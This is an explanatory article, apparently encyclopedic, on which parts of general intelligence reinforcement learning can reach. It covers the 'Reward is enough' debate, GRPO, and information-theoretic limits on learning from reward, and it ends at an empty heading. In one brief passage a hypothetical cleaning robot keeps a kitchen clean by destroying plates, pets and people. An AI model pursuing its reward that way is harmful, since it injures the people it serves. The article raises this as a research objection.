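# Which Problems on the Way to Artificial General Intelligence Are Hard for Reinforcement Learning

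## What would count as solving a problem with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and changes over time so that its actions earn more reward. Researchers have used RL to train agents to play Go, chess and Atari video games and to grip objects with a robot arm, and AI companies now use it in the later stages of training the language models behind chat assistants. Some researchers think that an agent that learns only from reward could acquire every human ability. Others think that some abilities have to come from elsewhere, such as the large body of text that humans have already written.

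A machine with that whole range of abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has no agreed definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a workable one, which is a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This definition does not require physical skill, and a system that meets it may still be far better than any human at particular things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kind of test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists several other definitions, including the ability to do most economically valuable work and the ability to carry out most human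 professions as well as a typical human.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of these definitions of AGI because it holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and it prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This choice matters for RL, which often needs a lot of practice. A system that trains slowly can still meet a definition based on level of performance, though at greater expense, but it fails one based on fast adaptation. The median-human definition is based on performance, although some tasks a median human can do, such as picking up a new job, require learning quickly.

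### Observation, action, reward

In a maze with one exit, an agent receives an observation at each step (which square it is on) and chooses an action (a move to a neighbouring square). It then gets a reward of 1 if the move reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. Everything outside the agent's decision-making is the environment. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count even a robot's own body as part of its environment.

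The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For a small maze, the policy could be a table with one row per square. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Before training, the agent moves almost at random.

The next reward alone would be a poor guide, since in the maze it is almost always 0. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

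$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent stands at a junction. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and takes three moves by the left corridor or ten by the right. The return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for turning left and $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, for turning right, so the discount makes the shorter corridor worth more.

A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its current policy. If the agent turns left half the time, the value of the junction is the average of the two returns, about 0.60. The advantage of an action is the return expected after it minus this value, which is +0.21 for left and −0.21 for right. Values let an agent learn from moves that earn no immediate reward. Once it has learned that the square beside the exit has a value of 1, reaching that square counts as progress, and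 such estimates can spread backwards through the maze one square at a time.

An agent that found the ten-move corridor first, and then always repeated the best thing it knew, would collect 0.39 forever. To find the better route, it sometimes has to try moves that look worse. This is called exploration, and it gets harder as the maze grows because the agent needs a longer run of lucky moves to reach its first reward.

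### From a reward to a better policy

Some RL methods learn values and pick whichever action has the highest one. The methods that matter most for language models adjust the policy directly, and the textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts their core idea, the policy gradient, in one line. With the advantage as the measure of how good an action was, it reads:

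$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. The term after the advantage is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more probable. The size of the advantage $A$ sets how far the parameters move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. At the junction, each left turn makes left turns a little more likely and each right turn makes right turns a little less likely, until the agent nearly always goes left.

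The probability of one walk through the maze is the product of the chances of each move the policy makes and each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. The agent can therefore improve without knowing the rules of the maze. It only has to act and see what reward follows, and this works just as well when the maze is replaced by a mathematics problem with a program that checks the answer.

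The updates are noisy because each one rests on a small sample of attempts, and Lambert points out that the noise is worse where rewards are sparse. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average return, reduces the noise without changing the expected update, which is why the formula uses the advantage even though the raw return would also work.

For a language model, the situation is a question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. A complete attempt at the question is a rollout. Estimating a value at every token normally takes a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question $G$ times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

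$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, and a checking program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. When only the final answer is scored, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a correct step in a wrong attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake.

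Researchers disagree about the division, and some later variants leave it out, which in this example would give +0.5 and −0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores the GRPO update scales with the group's standard deviation. An even split, as in the example, therefore produces the largest update, and a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed produces no update. They also find that dividing shifts weight towards questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

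### The problem and the methods

"Reinforcement learning" refers both to a problem and to the methods people use on it. Silver and colleagues compare it to mountain climbing, which can mean the task of getting up a mountain or the ropes and pitons used to do it. The RL problem is to choose actions that maximise total reward in some environment. RL methods are algorithms for doing this, such as the ones above. A maze with a reward at the exit is an RL problem even if someone solves it by drawing a map.

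Much of the dispute about what RL can do comes from confusing RL problems with the methods used to solve them. Suppose one person says conversation is an RL problem, because people who talk well get more of what they want. Another says RL cannot learn conversation, because an agent babbling at random would never produce a sentence that earned a reward. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the problem and the second is about a kind of method that starts from random behavior.

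Silver and colleagues make one claim about the reinforcement learning problem and another about methods for solving it. The first is their hypothesis that reward is enough, meaning that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The second is a conjecture that powerful trial-and-error learners in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent, though they give no guarantee about how much experience such learners would need. An argument against today's algorithms does not bear on the hypothesis about reward.

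Taken by itself, the problem sense is too generous to serve as a test. As Silver and colleagues acknowledge, a designer can express any behaviour as a reward by paying for exactly that behaviour, say one point for every grammatical sentence. RL then "covers" grammar, and nobody has learned whether a machine could pick grammar up that way. (Their own hypothesis is meant to be stronger: the abilities should arise as by-products of pursuing some other reward, as a hungry squirrel gets better at remembering where its nuts are.)

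Under a stricter and more informative standard, an RL method has solved a problem if an agent using it gains the relevant ability by pursuing reward, with an amount of experience that someone could actually provide. The role of reward is harder to check than the other conditions, because many agents have a great deal of knowledge before they receive any reward.

### Where the knowledge comes from

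Most of that earlier knowledge comes from other kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples paired with the right answers, such as labeled photographs. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts some parts of the data from other parts, so it needs neither labels nor reward. Pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, is mostly self-supervised. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of human-written text. This produces a base model that can already continue a text fluently, and RL can then modify it.

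Systems that use RL fall into three kinds, depending on where they get their knowledge. A system that learns from *reward alone* starts untrained and trains only on reward and on values it estimates from reward. The standard example is DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which began with random parameters and learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. The maze agent is another example.

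An agent with a *moderate extension* still learns only from its own interaction with the environment, but it learns more from each step. The maze agent could train a second network to predict what it will see after each move, and use those predictions to try out routes without walking them. Silver and colleagues appeal to such additions when they address the worry that reward is too poor a signal to learn from. Other moderate extensions include memory, bonus rewards for visiting unfamiliar squares, and a curriculum that starts with easy mazes.

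In a *larger system*, much of the knowledge comes from another source, such as human text, video or demonstrations, and RL is one stage or part. For example, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained base model, with 16 attempts per question and a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The paper credits the resulting reasoning ability to "pure reinforcement learning", which can mislead because DeepSeek did not skip pretraining. For the first version of the model, it skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. Before any RL, the model already averaged 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, whereas a network with random parameters could not have produced a readable sentence.

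The line between "moderate" and "large" is a matter of judgement. Somebody has to write the reward and order the curriculum, and both bring human knowledge into a system that supposedly learns by itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned from wins and losses without studying human games, but its designers gave it the rules so that it could search ahead. The line is also unclear when an agent gains human knowledge through its own experience. Silver and colleagues treat other people as part of an agent's environment, so a baby watching its mother is learning from its own experience. By the same reasoning, so is an agent that comes across a library and reads it, even though what it learns there is clearly human knowledge.

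We draw the line at the agent's own experience because people disagree about whether interaction and reward can produce an ability that was not there before. If an agent that had never been exposed to human language learned to hold a conversation, the ability would have come from interaction and reward. When a pretrained model converses well after a round of RL, we still have to find out how much of that the base model could already do. Sorting systems by how much machinery their designers add would give odd results. A network that predicts the environment can take a great deal of engineering, yet everything in it derives from what the agent did and saw. A few thousand worked solutions are easier to add, but they may contain ideas that the agent would never have reached.

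## Why might reward be enough in principle?

Silver and colleagues argue that an agent could acquire language, planning and social skill by pursuing one simple reward in a complicated enough world, even though these abilities seem to call for separate kinds of training. They reason that the agent could not earn much reward in such a world without them.

"Reward is enough" treats a squirrel's brain as an agent with a single reward for not being hungry. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose places to bury them and remember those places later. It also benefits from misleading other squirrels about where the nuts are. The squirrel isn't rewarded directly for memory or deception, but both help it get food. Similarly, a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness would need to tell dirty plates from clean ones and pick them up. It would do better still if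 it could predict messes from conversation and persuade small children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues' most extreme case is an agent that gets a reward of 1 each time it collects a round pebble. A weak agent would pick up whatever lay nearby. A stronger one would learn which beaches have pebbles and how the tides move them, and a very strong one might persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or set up a pebble-collecting company. The goal is trivial, but there is almost no limit to how well an agent can pursue it, and each improvement takes more knowledge of how things and people work. They conclude that the choice of reward may not matter much, since many different rewards would lead to similar abilities.

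The argument depends on the agent as well as its environment. Squirrels have long avoided hunger without learning to talk or build machines to harvest nuts, although both would bring them more food. Silver and colleagues allow for this by defining an agent as something with limited memory and limited time to think. What an agent learns from a reward therefore also depends on how it is built, and a pebble-collecting agent would already have to be an extraordinarily good learner to found a company.

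"Reward is Enough" cites Go as evidence, though a Go board is much simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen. Researchers used to treat openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had great trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned all the parts of the game at once, including opening sequences that were new to human players.

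### What success requires an agent to know

The squirrel and the robot are informal examples, and the lists of abilities are guesses about what would help. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for one ability, which is predicting the effects of one's own actions. Their agent receives goals instead of rewards. A goal might be to reach a certain state, or to achieve a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals in order. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. A world model is an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the true probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out such an estimate from it, with an error of at most

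$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most $k$ times in a long run of pushes, or for it to open more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so we can infer the probability from the value of $k$ at which its choice switches.

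If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.2, but it falls back to 0.1 if the agent maintains that relative success rate for goals of up to 201 subgoals. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate information about its environment if it can handle long tasks.

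The theorem holds however the agent was trained, but it has limits. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model, and any imperfect agent can remain ignorant of rare events. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption. A more important limit is that the theorem concerns agents competent at many goals, whereas the pebble collector has only one. Silver and colleagues expect a single goal in a rich world to break up into many different subgoals. This is plausible for pebble collecting, but the theorem does not establish it.

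### The hypothesis, the conjecture and the alternatives

None of this shows that trial and error would produce such an agent. That remains the separate conjecture of Silver and colleagues, which comes with no guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs. They also note that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Richard Sutton, who wrote the paper with Silver, put the difference between the two claims more bluntly in an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021): "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." (Whether a single number can express every goal is yet another question, which Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, keeps apart from this one.)

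The thesis allows an agent to learn to predict its observations, plan with those predictions and pick up skills by watching others, so long as all of this serves reward. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge has to be innate. For example, a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Such knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from the designer in machines. Silver and colleagues do not specify how much of it a designer may build in.

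"Reward Is Enough" argues that the other kinds of learning are not enough by themselves. An agent that only predicts has no basis for choosing one action over another, however accurate its predictions. An agent that imitates people can choose actions, but it may never get beyond what people already do. Learning from a fixed set of recordings has a similar limit. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show an agent how to build a nut harvester.

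These arguments work against prediction alone and imitation alone, but not against a larger system that gets most of its knowledge by predicting human text and then uses reward to decide what to do with that knowledge. They show that something has to select actions, but not that reward can supply everything else.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. Roitblat compares this to the Molière character who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton comes close to conceding the point in the AIhub interview, saying that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

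The complaint seems fair for intelligence as a whole, but it is weaker against claims about particular abilities. The definition of reward doesn't imply, for example, that a pebble collector needs language, and that claim would be false if a machine that blindly scooped gravel off beaches collected more pebbles than one that talked to people.

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among options that something else has supplied. A mouse dropped into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a method for searching the tree of possible moves, and a network that turns a board position into a probability for each move, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. This limits what AlphaZero shows about general intelligence, since turning a messy problem into one with defined rules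 and moves is a large part of solving it. But AlphaZero still combined legal moves into openings that nobody had given it, just as a writer with a fixed vocabulary can produce a new sentence.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, uses the kitchen robot example against those who proposed it. The robot could keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the plates, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, somebody has to tell it beforehand what it must not do, and that knowledge comes from outside the reward for cleanliness. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a useful robot, but it only weakly challenges the hypothesis, because a robot able to do all that would need plenty of perception and planning.

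Glukhov's objections about knowledge and language are harder to answer. An agent can hold false beliefs and still do well if outside constraints keep it from going wrong, so reward does not explain why knowledge should be true. People who create literature, philosophy and religion may get no reward for it, and can sacrifice a great deal. One could posit a reward for each, such as social cohesion for theatre, but that would again give every ability its own goal, which is the view Silver and colleagues set out to replace.

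On false beliefs, a defender can say that reward favours accuracy only to the extent that the reward depends on it. That fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an imperfect agent may know nothing about rare events. On literature and philosophy, Sutton suggests in the interview that human rewards probably include one for understanding the world, apart from food and drink. He adds that people do not know what their rewards are. This weakens the reply, since an unknown reward can account for almost any behaviour after the fact. A safer reply is that people who learned to speak for practical reasons could then use speech for other things, so reward would explain the ability but not every use of it.

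Glukhov also distinguishes optimisation from invention. One way to get a message through a noisy channel is to send it several times. More copies mean fewer errors but more data to send, and gradual adjustment can find the best number. A block code instead attaches a short summary to each block of data, which lets the receiver repair damage with little extra data. Glukhov holds that optimising a trade-off could never produce this idea, and that inventions are human creations. No number of copies amounts to a block code, but an agent that searched over programs for sending messages would have block codes among its candidates. It would remain uncertain how long the agent would take to find one.

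The same difficulty appears in a thought experiment in Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* Silver and colleagues argue from a list of abilities, and Alexander picks one that is not on it, designing RL agents. In the imagined environment, an agent types a program for a new agent and receives a reward equal to the new agent's measured quality. If the measure is good, this reward favours skill at designing agents. But Alexander's sample run opens with many turns of gibberish, each earning −1, until the agent types a valid program by luck.

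### One reward for every part of the agent?

Even a well-chosen reward may be the wrong training signal for some parts of an agent. Suppose a designer wants a bird to learn its song by practising. The part of the brain that controls the voice should get more reward the better the song sounds. The part that decides when to practise needs nearly the opposite signal, since a bird that sings badly has more to gain from practice than one that sings well. If both parts received the reward for good singing, a poor singer might well give up practising and look for food.

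Training perception with reward raises a worse problem. When a hiker notices a snake, the fright is unpleasant. If that fright weakened everything in the brain that led to it, the hiker would get worse at noticing snakes. Perception has to be accurate even when what it detects is unwelcome, so it needs a signal such as the error in its own predictions.

An agent that looks far enough ahead could get round both problems in principle. Practice improves a bird's later songs, so it can be worth more than foraging even while the song is still bad. A hiker who stops noticing snakes avoids some frights but will eventually step on one, which is much worse. But to learn from the bite, the hiker has to survive it and then trace it to poor eyesight rather than, say, the wrong boots. Separate learning signals make this unnecessary. Silver and colleagues already allow an agent to learn from predictions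 as well as reward, so the objection applies mainly to systems that learn from reward alone.

### Evolution as an existence proof

A reader's comment beneath Roitblat's essay offers a reply to the charge that designers supply the important parts. The reader grants that brains start with a lot of built-in machinery, but says that survival and reproduction shaped that machinery too. Silver and colleagues likewise treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. General intelligence can arise without human data, since evolution produced it with none to copy.

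Evolution is less clearly a case of reinforcement learning. Alexander points out that it involves no rewards, and that no simple count of offspring measures fitness. A mutation might make an animal more fertile but less able to stand heat. The animal's descendants could multiply for many generations before a heatwave killed them all, so it is hard to say what reward the first mutant should have received.

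Evolution's success is also weak evidence of how hard the task was. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a universe where human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with one where it develops on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In both, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom still think the evolutionary record should raise confidence in human-level AI somewhat, because its details rule out many hypotheses on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

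They also estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living insects at about $10^{24}$, and raise it to $10^{25}$ to include other animals. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running a billion times faster than life. Multiplying these gives $10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$ operations per second. Their estimates range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons have to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$ operations per second.

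Engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. At the low end of that range, simulating evolution would still be infeasible.

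Evolution also worked differently from current RL methods. Over a vast number of lives, it built brains that learn quickly, with innate knowledge and several ways of learning already in place, and each brain then learned from a single lifetime of experience. Silver and colleagues similarly say that evolution may explain the baby's brain, and that trial-and-error learning may explain how it becomes an adult's. A child's rapid progress is therefore poor evidence for what a network with random parameters could learn, because the child inherits the result of evolution's longer search. Evolution is stronger evidence that selection can build a good learner than it is that today's algorithms are already good learners.

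### The argument in 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) now say only that there is an argument that a single reward "may be sufficient" for broadly capable intelligence. They mainly criticize the reliance on human data. Copying people has made AI competent at many things, they argue, but human data cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

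They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments, and receive what they call grounded rewards. A grounded reward measures what an action led to, whereas much current training relies on a person's judgement of whether the action looks good. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported that it was tasty, but not from an expert who only read the recipe. Exam results, heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air can also serve as grounded rewards.

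Silver and Sutton concede that pursuing one fixed reward seems unlikely to produce an AI that people can direct. They suggest adding a second neural network that turns a user's wishes into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. This partly answers Glukhov, since people could correct the kitchen robot's reward as they went along, though only if they noticed the problem in time. Silver and Sutton say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

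They also acknowledge that RL without human data mastered games and other simulated tasks with precisely defined rewards, but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. Their example of the new approach, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and went on to achieve a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is therefore a larger system that combines RL with human data, even though it generated nearly all of its proofs itself.

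## How much can a learner get out of a reward?

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mostly from the rewards that their own actions bring. Information theory sets a limit on how much an agent can learn from each reward. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward therefore carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt takes.

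It often carries much less, because an answer the learner expected tells it little. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the average information per attempt is the entropy of the result:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail reward carries exactly 1 bit per attempt. At one success in 1,000 attempts, a success carries about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014, so the average is about 0.011 bits. The agent then needs almost 90 attempts to learn as much as it would from one attempt at 50%. An agent that fails only once in 1,000 attempts learns just as little per attempt.

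GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. At a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens in 98% of groups of 16. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore estimates how informative each question is likely to be and gives more attempts to questions of medium difficulty.

Next-token prediction doesn't depend on lucky guesses, because the text reveals the right token whatever the model expected. If the model gave that token a probability of 1 in 1,000, seeing it provides $-\log_2 0.001$, or about 10 bits. A learner that had to guess the token and heard only "right" or "wrong" would get 0.011 bits on average, nearly 900 times less. For an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens, the figures are 16.6 bits and 0.00018 bits, a gap of about 90,000. (The gap depends on there being many possible answers. With only two, hearing "wrong" also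 reveals the right one.)

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this comparison in late 2025 and added that a learner starting from nothing would spend most of its training at success rates where rewards carry almost no information. This assumes that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, so that going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Rewards would carry as much information as text only near the end of training.

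Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had drawn the same contrast in *Predictive Learning*, his 2016 keynote at the machine learning conference NIPS. As Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports, he compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of unsupervised learning, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised".

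The slides for LeCun's *A Path to AI* (2017) estimate how much information each kind of training signal provides. A reward gives "a few bits for some samples", a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting one part of a video from another gives millions of bits, although LeCun warned that "these are unreliable bits". The slides also quote Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain has 100,000 synapses to set per second, and only the senses supply data at that rate. The argument is weaker if evolution has already fixed much of the brain's wiring.

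### The cost of long attempts

These comparisons assume that an attempt takes as much computation as reading one token, but today's language models may write many thousands of tokens before they get a reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

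For pretraining, Ord starts from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, which caps the information in one token at about 16 bits. The cap falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of training it is closer to 3 bits, because a model trained on a lot of text can largely predict the next token.

For RL, Ord assumes a pass-or-fail reward and attempts of at least 10,000 tokens, in line with the published length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For agents doing work that would take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. Dividing 3 bits by these two figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, so his published range is only a rough order of magnitude. The range may also understate the gap in information per hour, since models generate text more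 slowly than they read it.

Ord cautions that he is comparing upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn far less than either. He adds that a reward with partial credit could carry more than one bit, and that plenty of text is nearly worthless to learn from, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### The combination lock

Scarce information can make learning slow or, in the worst case, practically impossible. The standard example is a combination lock. Suppose a lock with two buttons opens only if an agent presses the right one at each of 20 steps. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. An agent that presses at random needs about a million tries on average, and one that never repeats a combination needs half as many. Ten more steps would raise the average for random pressing to about a billion.

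The lock's combination contains very little information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that knowing the best of $m$ actions in each of $n$ situations gives $n \log_2 m$ bits if every policy is equally likely to be the best one. For the lock, this is 20 bits. But a random try is so unlikely to succeed that it gives only 0.00002 bits on average, so a learner needs about a million tries to get all 20. If the lock showed after each press whether it was right, a learner could find the combination in 20 presses.

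*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that an agent with a good internal description of its situation does not always do better. The proof uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level, and only one of the final positions gives a reward. Nothing happens by chance, and the agent can start from any position and has a map that is complete except for the location of the reward.

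The agent also has a description of each position, a list of $d$ numbers. In their first theorem, a weighted sum of these numbers gives the value of every position, under any policy, with an error of at most $\delta$. Even so, an algorithm that comes within half a point of the best possible reward with 90% probability needs a number of attempts at least proportional to

$$\min\{|S|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\}$$

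where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $H$ the number of levels. With 20 levels, an error of 0.1 and descriptions about 22,000 numbers long, all three terms are around a million.

The descriptions fail because each position's description points in a direction almost unrelated to the others. The agent could get the values nearly right by using the winning position's description as its weights, but it can find those weights only by first finding the reward.

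Another of their theorems covers agents that learn a policy directly, in problems where the best policy is an exact linear rule that separates right moves from wrong ones by a clear margin. A supervised learner can learn such a rule from relatively few labelled examples, and so can an agent that watches an expert. But an agent that learns only from rewards may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of levels or the length of the descriptions, whichever is smaller.

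These worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast in every environment meeting the conditions, but they don't show that most environments are as hard as the lock. Du and colleagues argue that their construction is not a rare exception, since almost any way of describing the positions leaves the tree hard. The tree is unusual in that its reward gives no hint until the agent has found it. A sensible reward for cleaning a kitchen could rate a half-cleaned kitchen above a dirty one. Exact values would also remove the difficulty. Du and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an agent in an environment without chance learns quickly if a weighted sum of its descriptions gives the best achievable values with no error.

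Newer work extends the lock example to language models. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats an answer as a string of zeros and ones and assumes that only complete answers receive a score. The number of answers that must be checked then grows in proportion to how rare rewarded answers are in the model's output. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified model that picks one of $k$ tokens at each of $N$ positions and trains only its last layer. If the model is no better than chance after pretraining, learning from the final result can take on the order of $k^N$ reward checks. A reward after every token reduces this to about $N \times k$. For the lock, this means 40 checks instead of a million, ignoring factors common to both cases.

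Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a model needs in training before it learns. They trained small language models on a puzzle world where the right answer was known exactly. When the right action was rare, the model in each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it would learn the action was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would succeed. At about 35 expected groups, the model had an even chance of learning it.

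For an action that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, with groups of 16, this means roughly 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. At the lock's odds, it would take about 37 million attempts. These figures are only illustrations, because the threshold changed with the learning rate and the size of the model, but a single lucky success was still seldom enough.

### Getting more from each attempt

An agent that can tell how well it is doing need not wait for the final reward. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) expresses this in bits. If the agent's chance of eventual success from situation $s$ is $p(s)$, it still has $-\log_2 p(s)$ bits to find. A move to situation $s'$ produces

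$$\log_2 \frac{p(s')}{p(s)}$$

bits of progress. Someone guessing at the lock starts 20 bits away. Each correct press doubles the chance of success, which is one bit of progress, and a wrong press reduces the chance to zero. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this chance is also the value function. An agent with accurate values would thus get a useful signal at every press, even though the lock itself gives only one at the end.

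Value estimates help an agent learn from a success, but an agent that learns from reward alone has to estimate values from rewards it has already received. Until it opens the lock for the first time, all its estimates are based on failure, so they don't lead it to that first success.

The values could come from outside, for example from a second model trained to score each step. This works well when the scores are accurate, as in the result of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, but rough scores may not be enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies a fixed language model that uses such a scorer to search for a good answer. It finds that, in the worst case, the search time still grows exponentially with the length of the answer unless the scores agree closely from one step to the next.

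Learning a model of the environment gives an agent more to learn from than reward alone, because the agent observes something at every step, even when it receives no reward. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) proposed adding self-supervised tasks to RL agents for this reason, to "mine more from the data" they already had. An agent can also practise inside a learned model. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) gives the example of EfficientZero, which plays dozens of simulated games for each step of a real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had practised for the same time.

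Prediction is a good answer to the claim that an agent can learn only one bit per attempt. That limit applies to methods that learn only from the final result, and a moderate extension can go well beyond it. But prediction does not solve the lock problem. The agent of Du and colleagues already has a perfect map and still needs an exponential number of attempts, because it can't learn where the reward is from anything it observes. A world model speeds up the search for reward only where observations are related to reward.

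### A few bits about the right thing

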